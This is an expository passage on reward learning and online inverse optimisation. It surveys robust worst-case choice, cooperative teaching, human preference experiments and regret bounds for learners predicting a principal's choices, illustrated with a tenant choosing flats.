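A learner that cannot identify the weights can still look for an action that is reasonably good under all the candidates. Most methods instead choose one reward consistent with the observed choices and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this choice is arbitrary and comes with no estimate of the possible loss. For each action, their learner finds the largest loss possible under any consistent reward, then takes the action for which that loss is smallest.

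Suppose the tenant who has chosen B once now faces the unreliable landlord. Trying for B has expected features of (1, 2.5), while A has (3, 0) and C has (0, 3). The ratio w₂/w₁ is between 1/2 and 2, and the learner scales the weights to add up to 1. Without a limit on the size of the weights, doubling them would double the loss, and there would be no worst case. The losses are largest at the two ends of the range.

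| Learner's action | Loss if the weights are (2/3, 1/3) | Loss if the weights are (1/3, 2/3) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Try for B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rent A with probability 1/3, otherwise try for B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Tossing a weighted coin gives the smallest worst-case loss, here 1/3. Lazzati and Metelli call this loss the uninformativeness of the data for this use. It measures how much the ambiguity matters. If 1/3 is too much to risk, the learner needs more data. The tenant's second menu, which lowered the upper limit on the ratio to 4/3, reduces the worst-case loss to about 0.27.

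The best answer depends on what the learner has to report. If someone asks how much better A is than trying for B, the difference could be anything from −1 to 1/2. The safest answer is the midpoint, −1/4, which is wrong by at most 3/4. If the learner has to report a reward, the safest one may lie outside the consistent set. For example, if the only candidates are (1,0) and (0,1), the closest report to both is (1/2, 1/2).

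A learner that acts for the worst case still needs a model of how the principal decides. The guarantee holds only if the true weights are in the consistent set, and in the example with the missing rents they are not. If the learner tries to be safe by allowing every planner, the consistent set includes every reward and its negative, and the worst-case loss is at least half of the maximum.

### A principal who wants the learner to understand

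In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell treat the principal and the learner as two players in a game. Both receive the principal's reward, but only the principal knows what it is. The principal therefore has a reason to teach, and the learner has a reason to pay attention or ask. The paper proves that the principal's best strategy is not always to act as it would alone.

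Suppose the tenant's weights are (0.6, 0.4). The tenant books a hotel for one night, and an agent who sees the booking then signs a year's lease. At first, the agent knows only that the weights add up to 1 and considers every weight on quiet from 0 to 1 equally likely.

| Hotel | Value to the tenant | Lease | Value to the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 1.2 | (30,0) | 18 |
| (1,1) | 1.0 | (20,20) | 20 |
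| (0,2) | 0.8 | (0,30) | 12 |

A tenant who considers only the hotel night when booking chooses (2,0), as would anyone whose weight on quiet is above a half. The agent's average estimate of this weight becomes 0.75, so it signs the lease for (30,0), and the tenant gets 19.2 in total. If the tenant books (1,1) instead, and the agent understands this as a request for balance, the agent signs the lease for (20,20) and the total is 21. Brown and Niekum's teacher chose among optimal behaviours, but this tenant gives up 0.2 on the hotel to give the agent clearer information.

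Both strategies are stable. Booking (1,1) is best for any tenant whose weight on quiet is between about 0.34 and 0.66, given how the agent responds. The agent's best lease is (20,20), given that these are the tenants who book (1,1).

The agent still has to know whether the tenant is teaching. An agent who thinks that the tenant chose the hotel only for the night will conclude from (1,1) that both weights are exactly a half, because only then is (1,1) optimal. It signs the right lease but is certain of the wrong weights. If it later has to choose between (7,0) and (0,8), it takes (0,8), which is worth 3.2 to the tenant, over (7,0), which is worth 4.2. An agent who knows that the tenant was teaching has only a range for the weights, so it has a reason to ask the tenant.

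### Experiments with people

Testing how well a method recovers people's weights is difficult because nobody knows those weights. Several experiments from 2026 avoid this problem by giving participants an objective. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants gave a real robot arm three demonstrations of each task. The researchers fitted a maximum-entropy reward to these and a fixed set of earlier demonstrations, and used a known true reward to score the movements that the fitted reward selected. The experiment compared unguided demonstrations with ones given after watching the robot or hearing an explanation of what it had not learned.

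Other experiments ask people to compare options instead of demonstrating a task. Participants in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) were told that a robot should keep a mug upright, stay close to the table and keep away from a laptop and a person. They answered ten comparison questions in each of two tasks. In *CRED* (2026), the instructions also defined the true reward, for example by mentioning that crossing grass might use more energy. With six questions per task, the method under test recovered the reward more consistently than the methods it was compared with, in navigation and on a tabletop. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) studied 101 people and measured regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on what it has learned.

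Assigning people an objective lets researchers check whether a method recovered it, but these experiments then measure how well people can pass on a goal they have just been given. They do not show whether the same methods would recover what people want for themselves, which may be harder to express as features and more subject to bias.

When participants act on their own preferences, researchers can compare the learned rewards only with each other or with behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) fitted two related methods to 52 people in a pedestrian task and 47 in a highway task. The two methods' rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the first task and 0.86 in the second. In the pedestrian task, the learned preference for moving up over doing nothing also correlated with how often participants moved up, with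 a median of 0.55 to 0.61. But in the highway task, both methods' rewards penalised speeding up less than participants' choices suggested, for at least 43 of the 47 people in every condition. This gap need not be an error, since choices also reflect what people expect to happen next. The agreement between the methods doesn't show that either reward is right, because two methods with similar assumptions about how people decide can make the same mistake.

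## Predicting the next choice without recovering the weights, 2017 to 2026

A learner can recommend good options without knowing the principal's weights, because an error in the weights matters only when it changes which option ranks highest. Online inverse linear optimisation is the study of how well a learner can do this over repeated rounds. In each round, the learner recommends an option from a new menu and then sees which option the principal picks.

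Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, compare the learner to a hospital resident watching an attending physician choose treatments. The resident sees which treatment the attending picks for each patient, but doesn't learn the reasons or how much worse the resident's own suggestion was.

The learner's regret in a round is again w·(pick − recommendation). The aim is to keep total regret over T rounds small, even if an adversary chooses each menu after seeing all previous rounds. Since regret depends on the units, we assume for now that w and every option have length at most 1, so the regret in any round is at most 2.

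Regret does not measure errors in any part of the weights that never affects a choice, such as the weight on rent when all rents are equal. Oki and Sakaue consider this appropriate, since optimal choices carry no information about such weights. If rents later begin to differ, an error in the weight on rent can cause losses, but with each loss the learner also sees the optimal choice, from which it can learn more about that weight.

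### Every correction is a cut

Most methods keep an estimate p of the weights and recommend the best option under it. Let δ be the pick minus the recommendation. Then

w·δ ≥ 0, because the principal picks the best option under w

p·δ ≤ 0, because the learner recommends the best option under p

Subtracting p·δ ≤ 0 from w·δ ≥ 0 gives (w − p)·δ ≥ 0, so each correction rules out the weights on one side of a plane through p, as in Amin and colleagues' ellipsoid method. Since p·δ is never positive, the round's regret, w·δ, is at most (w − p)·δ.

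In the example with the unreliable landlord, p = (1,1) and the tenant's correction gave δ = (2, −2.5). The regret is 8 − 7.5 = 0.5, while (w − p)·δ is 1.

*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses these inequalities to replace the menus with a simpler cutting-plane game, which Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues had isolated in 2021. The learner names a point p. An opponent sees p and answers with a unit vector v such that v·(w − p) ≥ 0. The learner loses v·(w − p), the distance from p to the hidden point w measured along v. Because δ has length at most 2, each round's regret is at most twice the loss in the game, so any method that limits total loss to L limits total regret to 2L.

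### Gradient steps, circumcentres and centroids

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced the online problem in 2017 and solved it with online gradient descent, which moves the estimate a little towards each correction:

new p = p + ηδ

With a step size η of 0.1, the learner in the landlord example updates its weights from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.75). Under the new weights, flat A scores 3.6 and trying for B scores 3.075, so the learner would recommend A next time. It still recommends B from the original menu of three flats. Both recommendations are right, although the ratio of its weights is 0.625 and the true ratio is 0.75.

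To bound the total regret, follow the squared distance from the estimate to the true weights:

|w − new p|² = |w − p|² − 2η(w − p)·δ + η²|δ|²

The middle term lowers the squared distance by at least 2η times the round's regret, and the last term raises it by at most 4η². If p starts at zero, the squared distance starts at no more than 1, and it can never be negative. Adding up T rounds gives

2η × (total regret) ≤ 1 + 4η²T

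and choosing η = 1/(2√T) makes the total regret at most 2√T. The average regret per round shrinks to zero, but the limit on the total keeps growing. It is 200 after 10,000 rounds and 2,000 after a million.

Sakaue and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee regret below order √T when an adversary may choose any sequence of linear losses. Here the losses are less arbitrary because a single w explains all the choices, a fact that Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel used in 2021. Their learner tracks the region of weights that could still be the true ones and takes as its estimate the region's circumcentre, the centre of the smallest ball that contains it. In the simplest form of this rule, a cut along the region's longest diameter leaves both ends in place, so the ball and its centre may not move. Fatemi and colleagues note that the regret can then grow in proportion to T. Besbes and colleagues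 enlarged the regions to avoid this and obtained regret of order d⁴ log T.

Gollapudi and colleagues replaced the circumcentre with the centroid, the region's centre of gravity. Any cut through the centroid of a convex region removes at least 1/e of its volume, or about 37%. Errors in the weights smaller than about 1/T hardly matter, because over T rounds they cost no more than a constant. A ball of radius 1/T has 1/T^d of the volume of the unit ball, and repeated cuts of 37% shrink one to the other in about 2.2d ln T steps. Each of those steps costs at most a constant, so the regret is of order d log T. (The full argument enlarges the region slightly, so that its volume cannot fall below that of the small ball.)

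Maintaining these regions takes a lot of computation, because every correction can add another side. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that the centroid method takes at least on the order of d⁵T³ operations per round. In 2025, they obtained the same d log T with the online Newton step, a refinement of gradient descent whose work per round does not grow with T. The learner keeps an estimate and a matrix that records the directions of past corrections, and it takes shorter steps in directions it has already corrected many times.

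### Regret that stops growing

A bound on total regret that does not depend on T also holds for an infinite sequence of menus. Gollapudi and colleagues gave such a bound in 2021, but it grew exponentially with d log d. They left open whether a bound polynomial in d was possible.

Oki and Sakaue found a finite limit on the learner's mistakes for M-convex menus, where only the order of the weights affects the choice. After each wrong recommendation, the learner can infer the order of at least one new pair of weights from the observed choice, so with d features it makes at most d(d − 1)/2 mistakes. They then lowered this limit by having the learner take as its estimate the centroid of the region containing all weights between 0 and 1 that fit the known order. Each mistake then removes at least 37% of the region's volume. All d! possible orders have equal volume and the true one always remains,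 so the volume never falls below 1/d! of the original. With ten features, this allows at most 32 mistakes, compared with 45 from counting pairs. In general, the regret is of order d log d.

Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, removed the restriction on menus and obtained regret of order d. The learner runs tests at many levels of accuracy, each of which accepts any option that is nearly optimal under one candidate for the weights. The learner recommends the option that wins a weighted vote of the tests. After seeing the actual choice, it drops the tests that rejected that choice and gives more voting weight to those that accepted it but not the recommendation.

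The log T disappears because precise tests are only needed to prevent small losses. At level j, the tests concern losses of about 2^(−j). Covering all possible weights at that accuracy takes a number of candidates that grows like 2^(jd), and the number of mistakes needed to find a good one grows like its logarithm, jd. The total cost is then roughly

d × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2d

However, the number of tests grows like T raised to a power proportional to d, which is impractical for all but the smallest problems.

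Cai and colleagues also obtained regret of order d, with only about d² operations per round besides finding the best option on the menu. They kept the matrix from the online Newton step but changed how quickly it grows. With one feature, the matrix is a single number h, and the proof adds 1/h to the regret bound each round. Under the usual update, h grows by a fixed amount each round, so these terms add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like log T after T rounds. They instead increase h by an amount proportional to √h, so the terms add up like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. Their total regret is at most 21d for any number of rounds. An automated system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the main proof from a single prompt.

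### No learner can do better than √d

Suppose that every weight is either 1/√d or −1/√d, with the signs chosen by coin tosses. In round 1, the menu contains one unit of the first feature and minus one unit of it, written {+e₁, −e₁}. Round 2 offers {+e₂, −e₂}, and so on through all d features. Earlier picks reveal nothing about the next sign, so any learner is wrong half the time on average. A wrong recommendation loses 2/√d, so the expected regret over d rounds is

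d × 1/2 × 2/√d = √d

With 100 features, the learner makes 50 wrong recommendations on average and loses 0.2 each time, for an average total loss of 10. For at least one set of signs, the loss must be at least that large.

The argument comes from Sakaue and colleagues, who stated the lower bound as proportional to d because the options in their version have lengths that grow with √d. Rescaling the options to length 1 turns d into √d. Cai and colleagues add that telling the learner the size of each loss in the cutting-plane game would not lower the limit. The learner has to commit before it has any evidence about the relevant feature, and the size of the loss arrives only after the round.

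In September 2026, Sakaue proved that this order, √d, is achievable with a randomised method. The learner compares every pair of available options, using matrices that summarise past choices at several levels of accuracy. It then recommends an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that the current evidence does not favour any single option over the random choice. The constant in the proof is 2²¹, or about two million, so the limit is lower than Cai and colleagues' only for problems with more than about ten billion features. The proof also does not give a polynomial limit on the running time, and Sakaue asked whether an efficient method could achieve the same order.

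### The October 2026 algorithm

Gupta and colleagues answered that question with a deterministic method whose regret stays below 13√d for any number of rounds. They start from Cai and colleagues' approach, in which each correction also "stretches" the space of weights along its own direction, so that later steps cover less ground in that direction. In the earlier method, stretches are permanent. Gupta and colleagues' learner can delete them. It starts with an estimate of zero and an empty list of stretches, and proceeds as follows:

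1. It recommends the best option under its estimate p, or under any fixed non-zero weights while p is zero.
2. If the principal picks the same option, the learner changes nothing. Otherwise it computes v, the direction from the recommendation to the pick, scaled to length 1.
3. It starts moving p towards v. Each stretch on the list slows the movement along its own direction.
4. If p gets far enough, along the direction of an old stretch, from where it was when the learner made that stretch, the learner deletes the stretch and continues the move without it.
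5. At the end of the move, it adds a new stretch along v.

The list defines a matrix H, which is the identity plus γᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ for each stretch i. The estimate moves in the direction H⁻¹v for a time α = 1/(3√d), and its speed along v at the end of the move is s² = vᵀH⁻¹v. The new stretch has strength γ = 1/(8s²), and the learner deletes it once p is 4αs² away along v, on either side.

The deletions matter most when successive corrections point the same way. Suppose w is at distance 1 from the starting point and every correction points straight at it. Without deletions, each move would be 8/9 as long as the one before, and the moves would total at most 9α, or 3/√d. With 100 features, that is 0.3, so the estimate would stay at least 0.7 away from w and the learner would lose at least 0.7 in the cutting-plane game in every round. With deletions, the oldest stretch disappears in the seventh round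 and later ones disappear as the estimate advances, which keeps the moves from shrinking toward zero. If the corrections instead point back and forth, the estimate stays near where it was, and the stretches remain and keep it from overshooting.

The proof again follows the squared distance from p to w, now measured so that stretched directions count for more. Adding a stretch increases this distance, and deleting it later gives a refund. Permanent stretches bring no refund, so Cai and colleagues had to keep them small, which cost them a factor of √d. Gupta and colleagues show that every deleted stretch pays for itself, and that those never deleted cost at most (81/8)α²d in total. The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and cannot be negative, so

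α × (total loss in the game) ≤ 1 + (81/8)α²d = 17/8

Dividing by α gives 6.375√d, and doubling this for the reduction from menus gives 12.75√d.

The table shows what the explicit limits allow for ten features.

| Method | Total regret after 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the maximum of 2 every time | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Gradient steps | 63 | 2,000 |
| Sakaue, September 2026 | 6.6 million | 6.6 million |
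| Cai and colleagues | 208 | 208 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 40 | 40 |
| Lower bound for any learner | 3.2 | 3.2 |

If the learner knows T in advance, plain gradient steps have the lowest limit of these methods for up to about 40 rounds per feature. The newer methods have the advantage in long sequences.

A system of AI agents based on Gemini 4 first produced the October proof, and Gupta and colleagues provide a computer-checked version in the Lean language. The basic algorithm takes about d² + Td operations per round on average, because the list of stretches can keep growing. If the learner skips very small stretches, the average falls to about d² log T. It is not known whether a learner can have regret of order √d with work per round that does not grow with T.

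### Menus drawn at random

Fatemi and colleagues consider a milder setting, in which every menu comes independently from the same probability distribution. The learner sees T menus and picks, and chooses an estimate that fits all of them, using a rule such as "take the consistent weights closest to a prior guess". They prove that with probability at least 1 − β, the chance that the principal's next pick is not among the best options under the estimate is at most

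2(d + log(1/β))/T

For ten features, 1,000 menus and 95% confidence, this is 2 × (10 + 3)/1,000, or about 2.6%.

The factor d/T arises because the estimate depends on at most d of the observed picks, and leaving out any other pick would not change it. With T + 1 random menus, of which the learner has seen all but the last, the last menu is no more likely than any other to supply one of the picks that determine the estimate from all T + 1. The chance that it does is therefore at most d/(T + 1). If it doesn't, the estimate from the first T menus already fits the last pick.

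But an estimate can fit every pick and still be useless. In an example from Fatemi and colleagues, an option is a pair of numbers, a₁ and a₂, each between −1 and 1, and a switch is on half the time. The features are a₁, a₂ and a third that equals a₂ when the switch is on and 0 when it is off. The principal's weights are (1, −1, 2). When the switch is off, an option is worth a₁ − a₂, so the principal picks (1, −1). When it is on, an option is worth a₁ + a₂, so the principal picks (1, 1).

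The estimate (1, 0, 0) fits all of these picks, because a₁ is always 1, so its set-level mismatch is zero. But all values of a₂ score equally under this estimate, so the learner has no basis for choosing one. If the learner always breaks the tie the wrong way, it loses 2 in every round.

The remedy is to stay away from the boundary of the consistent set, where ties occur. Fatemi and colleagues use an incentre estimate, which requires each pick x* to beat every alternative x by a margin at least as large as the distance between them:

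w·(x* − x) ≥ |x* − x|

The estimate (1, 0, 0) fails this test because it scores (1, −1) no higher than (1, 1). The estimate (2, −2, 6) passes and leads to the right option in both cases. With this rule, the chance that any option other than the principal's pick is best or tied for best under the estimate is still at most 2.6%. The method requires the consistent set to have an interior, which it always does if the menus are finite and every pick is the unique best option.

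Of the weights that pass the test, the shortest point in the direction furthest from all the boundaries of the consistent set. After the tenant's first choice of B, this is the direction of (1,1), in the middle of the wedge. After the second menu, the ratio of the weights is about 0.83. A circumcentre, by contrast, can lie on the boundary. In an obtuse triangle, for example, the centre of the smallest enclosing circle is the midpoint of the longest side.

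In simulations with 5, 10 and 20 features, the incentre estimate made the fewest errors, and the error of every method fell roughly in proportion to 1/T. These results do not guarantee accurate predictions when the source of the menus changes. For example, a learner that estimates a ratio of 0.83 would recommend trying for B with the unreliable landlord, because the estimate is above 0.8, but the tenant prefers A.

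### Why one lower bound grows and the other does not

Fatemi and colleagues also prove that, for a certain class of estimates, expected regret is at least

d log((T + 1)/(d + 1))

With d = 10, this is 45 after 1,000 rounds and 114 after a million, and it grows without limit. The regret of Gupta and colleagues' algorithm never exceeds a fixed limit, even when an adversary chooses the menus, so the same limit holds for random menus.

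Both results are correct, because the growing bound applies only to learners that must fit all past picks and that choose among the consistent weights by maximising or minimising a linear function. Such a learner always chooses a corner of the consistent set. In the example behind the lower bound, exactly d past picks determine that corner, so the chance that the next pick contradicts it is d/t in round t. Each error adds at least 1 to the total loss, and summing d/t over the rounds gives d log T. The bound does not cover Gupta and colleagues' learner, which never rules out any weights and whose estimate may contradict earlier picks.

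Fatemi and colleagues give another lower bound that does cover every learner: the error rate can fall no faster than order d/T. But the hardest distribution of menus may differ for each T, so adding these error rates over the rounds does not show that the total must grow. An error also counts the same whether the predicted choice is nearly optimal or far worse.

### What a limit on total regret leaves open

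A limit on total regret does not determine when the losses occur. The adversary could wait for years before offering the menu {+e₁₀, −e₁₀}, and a learner with a perfect record would still have to guess. A total regret of at most L allows at most L/ε losses larger than ε, a count like the 2017 mistake bound, but it does not limit the number of smaller losses. Ruling out endless small mistakes requires further assumptions. Kitaoka did so in 2026 for menus of integer options in a bounded range, where the best option is always unique and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

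The lengths of the weights and options must also have known bounds. If these are W and X, the limit on total loss becomes 12.75√d × W × X. The tenant's weights (4,3) have length 5 and the longest flat has length 3, so the limit is about 270. The worst recommendation from the original menu loses only 5, so the guarantee alone would allow more than 50 such mistakes, far more than a sensible learner would make with two features.

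The estimate p may remain poor even after a long record of good recommendations, as with the 2017 mistake bound. Gupta and colleagues prove that p always stays within √(17/8), or about 1.46, of the true weights w when w has length at most 1. But the initial estimate of zero is already within 1 of w, so this bound does not guarantee any progress.

### When the principal makes mistakes

The main theorems assume that every pick is optimal, but Cai and colleagues point out that the reduction to cutting planes only requires w·δ ≥ 0, meaning that the pick is at least as good as the recommendation. If the tenant takes the second-best flat after the learner recommends the third-best, the cut is still valid. The learner's regret is then measured against the flat the tenant actually chose.

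When a pick is worse than the recommendation, the cut may remove the true weights. Let C be the total shortfall of such answers in the cutting-plane game. Cai and colleagues can limit the learner's loss on the remaining rounds to 14d + 6C, but only if the learner has an upper bound on C in advance. Their stretches are permanent, which limits how far the estimate can ever move. An adversary could use false answers to push the estimate so far in the wrong direction that it can never return, and then answer honestly while the learner loses the same amount in every round. Gupta and colleagues' method uses deletable stretches. Its loss is of order √d + C, and it requires no knowledge of C.

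For M-convex menus, the learner can sometimes detect that the principal has made a mistake. If the picks imply that quiet outweighs light, light outweighs price and price outweighs quiet, at least one pick must be wrong. Oki and Sakaue's learner then discards its inferences and starts again. Each restart requires at least one new mistake, so with up to C wrong picks the regret is of order (C + 1)d log d, and again the learner doesn't need to know C. This version assumes that no two weights are equal, because equal weights could produce the same kind of cycle without any mistake.

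Counting wrong picks treats small and large losses alike. Other results depend instead on D, the total value that the principal loses through suboptimal picks. Dewasurendra's method has regret of order D + d relative to the best options. In 2025, Sakaue and colleagues obtained regret of order d log T + √(D d log T) relative to the principal's actual picks by running many copies of the online Newton step with different step sizes. They chose this comparison because a principal who always picks the same worthless option reveals nothing about w, and no method can then guarantee low regret relative to the best options.

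In November 2026, Sakaue removed the dependence on T in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*. The method extends Gupta and colleagues' deletions and combines several learners that differ in how much they allow for mistakes. Its regret relative to the picks is of order √d + d^(1/4)√D, and it does not require D as an input. If a principal loses 0.01 per round on average, the total loss D over a million rounds is 10,000. With ten features, the second term is then about 180, apart from a constant factor. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and every pick is optimal, the bound falls to order log(d + 1). This restriction on the weights rules out the random signs used to prove the √d lower bound.

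The same paper also covers contextual search, a related problem in which the learner predicts the value of each option and is told only whether its prediction is too high or too low. If each answer is correct with probability at least (1 + κ)/2, the expected total error is of order √d/κ², and no learner can improve on that order. Compared with perfect answers, this limit is about 1.6 times as large when answers are right 90% of the time (κ = 0.8) and 25 times as large when they are right 60% of the time (κ = 0.2).

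A soft-optimal principal keeps making mistakes at a steady rate, so D grows in proportion to T, and the limit on regret relative to the picks grows like √T. Average regret still shrinks to zero, and the learner may do better than the principal. The tenant with weights (4,3) and noise level 1 loses about 0.27 a year by sometimes taking A or C. A learner that always recommends B would avoid this loss. Systematic mistakes are harder to detect. If the tenant takes C every year by mistake, a learner that always recommends C has no regret relative to the picks, although the tenant loses 5 a year by following its advice.
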